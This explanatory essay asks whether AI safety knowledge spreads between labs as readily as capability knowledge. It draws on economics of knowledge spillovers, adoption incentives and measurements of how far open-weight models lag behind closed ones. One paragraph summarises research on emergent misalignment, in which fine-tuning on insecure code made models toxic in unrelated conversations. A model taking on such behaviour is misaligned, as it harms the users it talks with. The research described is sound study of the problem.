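# Do safety insights spread between AI labs as readily as capability insights?

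## What is being compared, and how could its spread be measured?

Companies that train large artificial intelligence (AI) models learn a good deal from one another by reading rivals' papers, hiring their staff, trying their products and hearing from friends what other firms are doing. Some of this knowledge makes models more capable or cheaper to build, and some helps keep them from doing harm. If the safety knowledge spreads more slowly, more firms will learn to build powerful models than will learn to control them. No one has measured the two rates side by side, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence. That evidence is easy to misread unless it is clear which kind of knowledge is spreading and how to tell when it has reached a firm.

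In this field, a lab is a company or institute that trains its own large AI models, and a frontier lab is one whose models are among the most capable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a periodic report card from a US think tank, grades nine leading labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. xAI now goes by SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

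### Capability insights and safety insights

A capability insight is knowledge that lets a lab build a more capable model, or an equally capable one more cheaply. One example is the 2022 Chinchilla result, in which DeepMind researchers found that a lab with a fixed amount of computing power often did better to train a smaller model on more text. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report on how labs might guard such knowledge, cites the result as an example of a discovery that shifted best practice.

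Muon, a more recent example, is an optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters at each step. Labs had used another optimizer, AdamW, almost without question for close to a decade. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Muon reaches the same prediction error in roughly half as many steps as AdamW, and both DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, have trained large models with it. In a separate test, reported in *Muon* (2025), the optimizer needed 48 to 52 per cent as much computation as AdamW.

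A safety insight helps a lab find, measure or reduce the harm its models could do. In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained well-behaved models on computer code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also became toxic in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as teaching material.

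OpenAI's safe-completions training is a more practical safety insight. Earlier safety training relied on refusing risky requests outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer method, in which the training reward scores the answer itself for both safety and helpfulness. When a question could come from a chemistry student or a poisoner, the model learns to leave out the operational detail and still give what help it safely can.

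Emergent misalignment is a finding that a model behaves badly under some condition. Safe-completions is a technical method, something a lab does to a model or puts around it, such as a training step or a filter. Safety insights also include practices, which are an organisation's routines, such as a review that must approve each model before release. A frontier safety policy is also a practice. It is a published document in which a lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers have published such policies since 2023, most of them concerned with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

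Findings, methods and practices probably spread differently, though this is an inference from what they consist of. A finding can fit in a sentence, and a rival can test it the same week. A method comes with settings, data and failure modes that a paper may leave out. A practice is easy to write down, but it works only where somebody has the authority to delay a launch, and a rival cannot get that authority from a document. Comparing how fast the Muon optimizer and frontier safety policies spread would mean comparing a method with a practice, so any difference in speed might have nothing to do with safety.

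### Disclosure, replication, adoption

When people say that an insight has spread, they may mean that a rival lab has learned of it (disclosure), can reproduce it (replication), or has started using it in its own models or routines (adoption).

A hypothetical case shows how much these can differ. Lab A, a competitor of Lab B, builds a filter that reads a model's internal activity and blocks help with making dangerous pathogens.

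| Date | Event | Stage reached at Lab B | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Lab A gets the filter working and tells no one | None | |
| 1 March 2024 | Lab A publishes a paper | None | 0 |
| 1 April 2024 | Lab B's safety team reads the paper | Disclosure | 1 month |
| 1 November 2024 | Lab B's own version matches the published results | Replication | 8 months |
| 1 March 2026 | Lab B releases a model with the filter switched on | Adoption | 2 years |

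An analyst could correctly report that the filter spread in a month, based on when Lab B's staff knew about it, or in two years, based on when it appeared in released products. Measuring from Lab A's first working version adds six months to each figure. Suppose also that a Lab C rebuilt the filter but dropped it because it blocked too many harmless biology questions. An average taken only over labs that adopted the filter would leave Lab C out.

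Health researchers have already run into this problem in measuring how long research takes to reach clinical practice, which is often said to be 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found three estimates of 17 years. These don't confirm one another, because each covers a different interval. Balas and Bohen measured the time from original research to use in practice, partly by adding up other people's estimates for separate phases. Grant and colleagues traced citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborns. Wratschko measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Only one study in the review followed research through to implementation, the stage patients would care about.

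AI safety also has a gap between what is known and what is done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, those methods were public and somebody had not adopted them. One likely reason is the safety tax, which is the burden a safety method places on the lab that uses it, in money, delay or lost performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique when this tax is low. This is the judgement of people who design such techniques, not a measurement of adoption, but the reasoning seems sound. A lab has less to gain from a pathogen filter, which mostly protects other people, than from Muon, which benefits the lab the first time it is used.

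The stages also don't have to happen in order. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety research group Redwood Research, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. They may have worked it out independently or heard about it. Measuring the lag from the publication of DeepMind's paper would therefore give a negative number for both labs.

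### Written and tacit knowledge

Part of what a lab knows is recorded in papers, code and internal documents. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and pass on mainly by working together. For example, an engineer who has overseen several large training runs can tell which fluctuations in the error curve will pass and which indicate a problem, but might struggle to explain how.

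A lack of this kind of knowledge can hold up replication long after disclosure. After OpenAI publicly described its language model GPT-3 in 2020, other groups tried to build similar models. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study of those attempts, ranks the difficulty of acquiring the machine learning and engineering expertise to get a very large model to train properly as the second-largest obstacle, ahead of a lack of original ideas.

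Other insights need hardly any of this. Experts at a workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The RAND report places training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code at the opposite extreme. It finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easily its owner can protect it. Much also depends on whether the receiving lab has staff skilled enough to understand the insight, an ability economists call absorptive capacity.

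### The channels

Knowledge of either kind can reach a rival in six ways. Labs publish papers and technical reports. Researchers change jobs and take their know-how with them, often enough that Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) likens frontier AI to a single connected ecosystem. They also talk, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip among the ways innovations get from one lab to another. Labs study each other's products by probing released models, examining open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), or training a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Some labs sign agreements to share certain information. Finally, the law requires labs to make some disclosures. California's SB 53, for example, requires reports every three months on the risks of models that a lab uses internally, although these go to a state office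 and not to competitors.

Different channels carry different kinds of information. A paper conveys what its authors wrote down, while a new colleague also brings tacit knowledge. A product may reveal only that something is possible, but Epoch AI suggests that even this can help, because rivals will put more effort into reproducing a breakthrough once they know it is possible.

### Obstacles to measurement

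Many insights advance both safety and capability. The RAND report lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, among its examples of valuable algorithmic insights, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists it among safety techniques. Whether an analyst counts it as a safety or a capability insight could determine the result of the comparison.

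In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the first principal component, the single dimension along which the models differed most. This accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match what people prefer and which researchers often treat as a test of alignment, the rank correlation was 0.79. Capability tests correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. A lab could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model, without learning anything about safety. The study covers only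 benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the insights behind them overlap to the same degree. But anyone who uses improved safety scores to identify safety insights will mistakenly include many capability insights.

Secret use is a separate difficulty because it leaves no trace. The economist Paul Krugman wrote of knowledge flows that "they leave no paper trail". Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1992), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, replied that patents do leave a partial one, since each patent cites the earlier patents it builds on. They acknowledged that a patent examiner may add a citation to work the inventor had never seen, and that a firm that prefers secrecy files no patent. AI labs leave less evidence, since commercial training runs, unlike research papers, don't come with citations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe some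 training tricks as "virtually invisible" from outside. Safety methods can be just as hard to see. Buck says the public knows very little about what frontier labs do in character training, which shapes how a model presents itself and behaves. A lab could have adopted a rival's character training method years ago without outsiders being able to tell.

Outsiders can trace only the insights that were disclosed or leaked, so any sample omits the ones labs kept secret. If labs guard capability insights more closely, the sample will make capability knowledge seem to spread faster than it does. The same error applies to safety knowledge if labs withhold embarrassing findings about their own models. Without some idea of how much of each kind labs withhold, nobody can say which error is larger.

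### What an ideal comparison would record

A proper comparison would start with a register of safety and capability insights, compiled inside the labs before publication and including those the labs never meant to publish. For each insight, it would record the date it first worked, how much of it anyone had written down, and what it cost or saved. For each rival lab, it would record the dates of disclosure, replication and adoption, the channel through which the insight spread, and whether the rival had found it independently. It would also count the rivals that considered and rejected an insight.

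Analysts would then want to compare a training method for capability with a training method for safety of similar complexity. Matching insights by how burdensome they are to adopt is more awkward. If safety insights spread slowly because of that burden, matching each one with an equally burdensome capability insight would hide a real gap. Analysts would have to run the comparison both with and without this matching.

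Hydraulic fracturing, in which firms pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas, has come close to having such a register. Trade secrets are hard to observe because their value depends on nobody disclosing them. But nearly every US state with much fracturing makes firms list the fluid's ingredients, and some of those states require a firm to justify each ingredient it withholds as a trade secret. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, could therefore count the secrets at each well without knowing what they were. AI has no such register for either capability or safety insights.

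## What does the economics of knowledge spillovers predict?

For more than sixty years, economists have studied how knowledge passes between competing firms. A spillover is the benefit that one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Hardly any of this work is about AI, and still less is about AI safety, but it includes measurements of how fast knowledge spreads in other industries and an explanation of why a firm might give one piece of knowledge away and guard another.

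### Why firms struggle to keep knowledge to themselves

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes knowledge as an awkward commodity. Only one firm can melt a given tonne of scrap metal, but any number of firms can use the same discovery at once, and telling them about it often costs very little. The best price for society is therefore close to zero, but at that price nobody makes money by discovering things.

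Knowledge is hard to charge for. The first buyer can copy it and resell it. A careful buyer will want to hear the secret before paying, and after hearing it has it for nothing. A firm that uses its knowledge in a product reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents prevent only some of these losses. Arrow imagined an inventor who hears that a certain metal resists high heat and starts testing chemically related metals. That inventor has plainly used the first discovery, but a patent system able to work out the right payment would be impossibly complicated.

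Arrow concluded that private firms will do too little research, especially basic research, which is mainly used as an input to other research. He also pointed out that when a firm does keep the value of a discovery to itself, too few people use it. A field may therefore produce few findings because they spread quickly, or many findings that hardly anyone uses. So even good evidence that labs do too little safety research would not show that safety research spreads slowly.

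### How fast and how far knowledge leaks

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly technical information reaches rivals, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

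These are disclosure times, and replication can take much longer. In a 1981 study of 48 product innovations, Mansfield and his co-authors found that rivals had imitated about 60 per cent of the patented ones within four years. The samples differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable estimate of the delay between disclosure and replication. But a rival may understand a product after one year and still have no version of its own after four.

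Whether firms publish also seems to matter. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan measured how long it took one firm to cite another's work. In the same companies, the most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, presumably because a firm has to finish its own work before it can cite anyone else's. If AI follows this pattern, whichever kind of insight labs publish more freely should reach rivals sooner, and any difference in speed between safety and capability insights may have little to do with safety itself.

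Distance also slows the spread of knowledge. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) compared the locations of patents with those of later patents that cited them. Inventors in one field often cluster in one place, which could produce local citations without local learning, so the researchers matched each citing patent with a control patent of the same technical class and date. In the 1992 draft, patents that cited work from 1980 were two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area as that work, even excluding firms' citations of their own patents. The published article also found that this local advantage fades very slowly, and that more basic inventions do not seem to spread faster than others. A similar later test, *Localized Knowledge Spillovers*, found citations four to six times as likely as expected to come from the same research cluster in the north-eastern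 United States.

This suggests that AI labs near one another should learn from each other sooner than distant labs such as Mistral in France or DeepSeek in China learn from them. Nothing in the patent evidence suggests that distance slows the spread of safety knowledge more than that of capability knowledge.

A firm's research can help other firms by giving them ideas, but it can also hurt competitors by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen tried to measure both effects in their 2013 article *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. They used firms' patent classes to measure how similar their technology was, and the products they sold to measure how closely they competed. This let them separate the two effects, because some firms work on similar technology without competing for customers. Using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001, they found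 that the benefit to other firms from new ideas was larger than the harm from lost customers. Research earned a return of about 21 per cent for the firm that paid for it and about 55 per cent for the economy as a whole.

That gap is an average over ordinary industrial research, most of which aims at better or cheaper products, so it fits capability insights better than safety insights. The calculation uses firms' output, which would not include the benefit to the public of preventing an accident. The gap for safety research is probably wider, but no comparable study has measured it.

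### Learning from outsiders takes expertise

Even free knowledge is of little use to a firm that lacks the absorptive capacity to understand it. In a 1990 article, Cohen and Levinthal argued that this capacity depends mostly on what a firm's staff already know, and that firms build it by doing their own research. Research therefore produces both discoveries and the ability to learn from other people's discoveries. A firm may keep paying for research that also benefits its rivals, because it needs to do research to benefit from theirs. This is a reason to be less pessimistic than Arrow about how much research firms will do.

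Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (2013), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, a reprint of a 1987 article, note that an invention can be public and still fail to spread on competitive terms. Cohen and Levinthal add that expertise accumulates, so a firm that stays out of a field early on may later fail to notice important developments in it.

Training a large model requires people who can judge a new optimizer, but not people who can judge a new test for deceptive behaviour. So nearly every lab should be able to absorb capability insights, while labs that have already invested in safety should be best able to absorb safety insights. This is an inference from the theory, since the sources here include no counts of the relevant staff.

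Secrecy might even correct some of the imbalance. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a partly speculative essay on why labs leave safety work unpublished, suggests that if careful labs keep their results private, other labs may have to build safety teams to satisfy regulators or the public. Those teams would probably understand the methods better than a lab that copied them from a paper. But a careless lab under no such pressure could go without a safety team.

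### Why rivals trade know-how

Competitors sometimes share knowledge deliberately, as well as leaking it. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American minimill firms, which make steel by melting scrap. He chose the four largest, six at random, and Quanex, which others in the industry had pointed out as an exception to this sharing. Staff at every firm except Quanex routinely traded production know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. They kept no tally of these favours but expected favours in return. Von Hippel couldn't check the managers' reports independently, but he found them detailed and very similar across firms.

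One of the more open firms worked out how to roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make. It kept the technique secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, at a time when a typical minimill product cost about $284 a ton to make. Then its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Von Hippel's model shows why the sales department's view was reasonable. Suppose two firms each start with one piece of know-how that the other lacks, and both pieces are worth the same. Let *R* be the profit a firm makes from a piece when both firms have it, and Δ*R* the extra profit from keeping it exclusive.

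- If both share, each ends up with two pieces and earns 2*R*.
- If neither shares, each earns *R* + Δ*R*.
- If only one shares, the silent firm earns 2*R* + Δ*R* and the generous one earns *R*.

In any single exchange, a firm does best by listening and saying nothing. But engineers meet again, and a firm that never returns favours stops getting them. Over many exchanges, sharing earns more than silence if 2*R* > *R* + Δ*R*, or *R* > Δ*R*, which means that the know-how a firm receives is worth more than the exclusivity it loses. If *R* is 10 and Δ*R* is 3, each firm earns 20 when both share and 13 when both stay silent. If Δ*R* is 30, as it might be for a unique rolling technique, sharing still earns 20 but silence earns 40.

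Engineers at aerospace firms described behaviour that fits this condition. They normally swapped know-how freely, stopped when a competition for a big government contract approached, and resumed once the contract was awarded. In the few months before the award, a rival without the know-how had no time to work it out independently, so keeping the same know-how exclusive was worth more. Von Hippel also suggested that some of the rapid leakage Mansfield measured may have been trade, in which case the firms were getting something in return.

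A capability insight that puts a lab ahead has a high Δ*R*, and the model predicts that the lab will guard it. Knowledge of a hazard usually gives its owner a much smaller advantage. Von Hippel cites chemical companies that told competitors about the dangers of dioxin, a toxic by-product, as a case where sharing may be good for business.

In AI, keeping quiet about a hazard could even lose a lab money, if an accident at one company turned the public against all of them. Δ*R* would then be negative. With Δ*R* at −3 and *R* still at 10, a lab that shares earns 20 if its rival also shares and 10 if it doesn't. A lab that stays silent earns 17 and 7 in those same cases. Each lab now earns more by sharing whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other.

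However, a common reputation discourages labs from adopting safety measures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that when customers judge an industry as a whole, each firm can take fewer precautions and rely on the good reputation of the others. So the same lab could have reason both to warn its rivals about a danger and to spend too little on preventing it.

Reciprocity could also shut out the labs that most need help. Minimill engineers traded with people who had something to offer, and a lab with no safety researchers has little to offer. Reciprocity matters less when Δ*R* is zero or negative, because the giver then loses nothing by sharing. But for safety know-how with some commercial value, an informal trading network would mostly connect labs that are already good at safety.

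### A safety method that everyone knows and nobody uses

One lab's decision to share an insight and another lab's decision to use it depend on separate calculations. Suppose a safety method costs a lab $10 million to adopt and earns it $4 million through fewer complaints and less disruption. The total benefit to everyone, including the lab, is $30 million, mostly because other people avoid harm. A capability trick also costs $10 million to adopt but earns the lab $40 million. Both appear in free papers on the same day, and the lab's engineers understand both.

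The lab adopts the capability trick and makes a net gain of $30 million. It turns down the safety method, which would leave it $6 million worse off, although society would gain $20 million after costs. Both insights were disclosed equally fast and the lab could have replicated either, so the difference arises entirely at adoption.

The $10 million includes computing power as well as wages. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a model of how a lab divides its computing power, Gan (2026) notes that safety research, capability research and paying customers all compete for the same chips. A lab that uses chips for safety research gives up whatever they would otherwise have done.

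Liability, customer demand or regulation could each change the lab's decision. Of the $30 million in benefits, $26 million goes to outsiders. If courts made the lab pay for half of the harm it causes them, the method would save the lab an expected $13 million in damages. With the $4 million it already gains, the lab's total benefit would be $17 million, well above the cost. Even liability for a quarter of the harm would be enough to make the method worth its cost to the lab.

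But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the $26 million represents a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $26 billion disaster. Half of the damage would be $13 billion, but a lab with only $5 billion to lose faces an expected bill of $5 million instead of $13 million, so the method is no longer worth its cost to the lab. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and Trout lists this among the reasons liability alone may produce too little care.

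Customers might instead pay the lab an extra $7 million for a safer product, or a regulator might fine it $15 million for not using the method. The table applies each change separately to the original case.

| Case | Gain or avoided loss ($m) | Cost ($m) | Net effect on the lab ($m) | Does the lab adopt? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Capability trick | 40 | 10 | +30 | Yes |
| Safety method alone | 4 | 10 | −6 | No |
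| Safety method, liability for half of outsiders' harm | 17 | 10 | +7 | Yes |
| Same liability, but the lab has only $5 billion to lose | 9 | 10 | −1 | No |
| Safety method, customers pay $7 million extra | 11 | 10 | +1 | Yes |
| Safety method, $15 million fine for going without | 19 | 10 | +9 | Yes |

Customer demand could encourage the lab to adopt the method but also discourage it from sharing it. Customers may pay the extra $7 million only while the lab is visibly safer than its competitors. If every lab used the method, that premium might shrink to $2 million, and the lab would gain only $6 million from a method that costs it $10 million.

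A fine creates less of a conflict, since the lab has to use the method whatever its rivals do, but some conflict remains. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that labs may withhold safety results because they hope for stricter laws, under which a lab that already complies could take customers from those that don't.

The same essay gives a reason for secrecy that von Hippel's model leaves out. A lab that invents an effective but expensive safety method may prefer not to publish it, because people would ask why the lab wasn't using it. The method in the example, which costs 10 and earns 4, could cause this embarrassment. Some safety knowledge may therefore stay secret even though it has no competitive value.

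### Evidence from self-driving cars

People who work with safety knowledge in the self-driving car industry think it gives their companies a competitive edge, whereas much of this reasoning assumes it gives little. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 about records of crashes and near-crashes, and found that they considered safety knowledge private. One interviewee called data "the new gold" (also quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*), reasoning that the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market.

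The interviewees agreed that sharing data would be useful. One called it crazy how many autonomous cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. But they worried about what their data would reveal, more than about privacy, since most of them already blurred the faces of people on the street. They feared it would show how the company defines safety, how it has built its machine-learning systems, where its cars tend to fail and where responsibility for an accident might change hands. One team, for example, searched its recordings for people lying on the ground, because a serious collision with a cyclist often ends that way. A rival who obtained the team's dataset might learn to do the same.

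None of the interviewees reported using outside safety-critical data to design their vehicles. So safety knowledge in this industry did not easily leave companies or enter them, contrary to the prediction that it should leak.

Twelve people recruited through the researchers' professional networks can't represent a whole industry. More fundamentally, their answers are hard to apply to AI because safety and capability are nearly the same thing for a self-driving car, which has to avoid collisions to drive well. Crash records therefore help companies build the product as well as prevent accidents. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that buyers already demand safe cars, that a narrow technology attracts regulation sooner, and that companies must demonstrate safety before putting their cars on the road. Developers of language models face weaker versions of all these pressures.

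Even carmakers don't always keep commercially valuable knowledge secret. Sandhaus and colleagues recall that Volvo let other manufacturers use its original safety belt patent for free, which reportedly saved millions of lives. One famous example is weak evidence about what companies usually do, but it shows that a firm can choose to give away safety knowledge that customers would have paid for.

Some AI safety knowledge therefore seems to have commercial value. Trout observes that a lab which stopped its models from presenting invented claims as fact would gain a large advantage, because unreliability keeps customers from using AI for important work. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward. If this is right, we should expect labs to guard knowledge about everyday reliability closely and adopt it quickly, much as they do with capability insights. We should expect knowledge about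 rare disasters to pass between labs more easily but change their behaviour less.

### Do spillovers leave safety research undersupplied?

Trout applies Arrow's argument to AI labs. Exploratory safety research costs a lot before it produces results, which competitors can then use without paying. A lab that would get only a small share of the benefit has little reason to start. Trout excludes refinements of established methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, because labs readily fund them. He is more concerned about young fields, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or controlling models that nobody can trust.

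As evidence of neglect, Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Among respondents who saw a description of safety research that included work on biased decisions, the total was about the same but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey records researchers' opinions about what labs should do, so it can't establish how much research would be worth its cost.

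Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm, ideally through a single insurer, which the labs might own together. That insurer could pay for safety research once and share the results with its members. The labs that benefited would also be paying for the research, so spillovers would no longer discourage it. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the article.

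Labs still have private reasons to do safety research even when rivals benefit from it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to align models with what people want, and later made chatbots commercially successful. Cohen and Levinthal's argument also implies that a lab with its own safety researchers can make better use of everyone else's work. But these incentives are strongest where safety research improves a product or helps a lab learn something it wants to know. They give labs little reason to develop precautions against disasters that customers never think about.

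The undersupply argument also depends on safety results spreading quickly. If a lab could keep its results secret, it would lose nothing to free-riders. Secrecy would instead harm society by causing several labs to duplicate the same work while some of them released models without the best available protection.

### Could safety research slow only the careful labs?

Some people who favour regulation worry that safety research could do harm if only careful labs adopt its results. They reason that extra precautions take time and computing power, so each new method slows the careful labs but not the reckless ones. More capable models attract more investment and help labs build the next ones, so a small lead could grow and a reckless lab might eventually end up in front.

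Suppose, in the earlier example, that a careful lab adopts the safety method and loses $6 million, while its reckless competitor declines. After ten such methods, the careful lab is $60 million behind. The public benefits from each method while the careful lab stays among the leading labs, but those benefits shrink if customers and investors move to its competitor.

This argument is sound for methods that cost a lab more than they earn it, but it doesn't cover research that makes such methods cheaper. If researchers cut the cost in the example from $10 million to $3 million, the reckless lab would have a selfish reason to use the method too, because it would make a profit of $1 million. That kind of research would narrow the gap between the labs.

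A safety method also need not slow capability research, even if it uses a lot of computing power. Gan models a lab that can take computing power for safety either from capability research or from its customers. If it takes the power from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule. In one scenario, this lowers an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over an 18-month period. The figures illustrate a trade-off under Gan's stated assumptions and are not estimated from real accidents. The model also includes only one lab. If there were a competitor, unhappy customers could leave, and the lab would have less money for its next AI model.

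So far, cautious labs haven't obviously fallen behind. Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index while remaining one of the leading developers. That is a single case, and people who expect a gap to build up over several generations of models could reasonably answer that it is too early to tell.

People who want regulation also need safety research, because a government can't require a test that nobody has invented. Once a method exists, a rule can change who bears its cost. With the $15 million fine from the earlier example, both labs adopt the method and end up $6 million worse off than before, so the careful lab doesn't fall behind the other.

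## How quickly do capability insights reach rival labs?

Labs are likely to adopt capability insights quickly, since a lab that uses one usually profits whatever its rivals do. By most estimates, a lab's rivals take three to eight months to match its model's test scores. These estimates measure the spread of insights only indirectly, because outsiders can't see the insights pass between labs.

### How far open-weight models trail

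Most of this work compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. The research group Epoch AI makes this comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. It had earlier put the gap at three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

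For the 2026 figure, the researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag for each day is the time between the two dates. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. This is above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. Going by those scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was just over six months behind on 28 May 2026.

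The scores are uncertain, however, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This test is generous, because a model can pass it even if it is probably worse than the older leader. The average lag was four months under this test and six months when the model had to have a strictly higher score. Six months seems more realistic, because Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

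Even six months may be too low an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models.

Other groups have used different tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that it says developers could not have trained on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only the skills needed for cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the same skills with a separate Epoch AI index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task open and closed models can handle, and Raschka's *How Far Behind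 Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days until an open-weight model matched an earlier frontier score. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones, whether open or closed.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, overall index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Same, from January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
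| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight model and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |
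| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models, overall index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the length of the tasks. On short cyber exercises, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to a model released five months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which was not the best available at the time. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

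### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight developers usually have much less computing power than the leading closed labs, so their lag is a poor guide to how fast those labs catch one another. A better guide is Epoch AI's measurement of how long each model held the top ECI score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by the end of June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, 98 days, belonged to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers).

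But the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in late March 2025. OpenAI had therefore led for 194 days. It regained the lead in April 2025 with o3 and kept it until at least October with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn. Each of OpenAI's two leads lasted about six months, more than three times the median for a single model.

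More labs have since come close to the top. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that six labs had a model scoring above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June, and that the top three models came from three different labs. By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the ECI, and Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

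### Why equal scores don't show that an insight has spread

Suppose Lab A finds a training method that needs half the usual computation. Lab B doesn't know about it but buys twice as many chips and matches Lab A's score four months later. A chart of their scores would show a four-month lag, although no knowledge passed between the labs. The same lag could appear if Lab B discovered the method independently or found a different one that works equally well.

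Developers can also raise a score by practising for the test. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which its developer, Moonshot, published results (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But when CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 in the same 32-step attack simulation that AISI used for DeepSeek, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose and ran, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

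Scores can also make the spread of knowledge look slower than it is. Even if a lab learns exactly how a rival built its model on the day the model is released, it still has to train its own, which might take three months in Epoch AI's example. A lab without enough chips may fully understand an insight and still never match the rival model that uses it.

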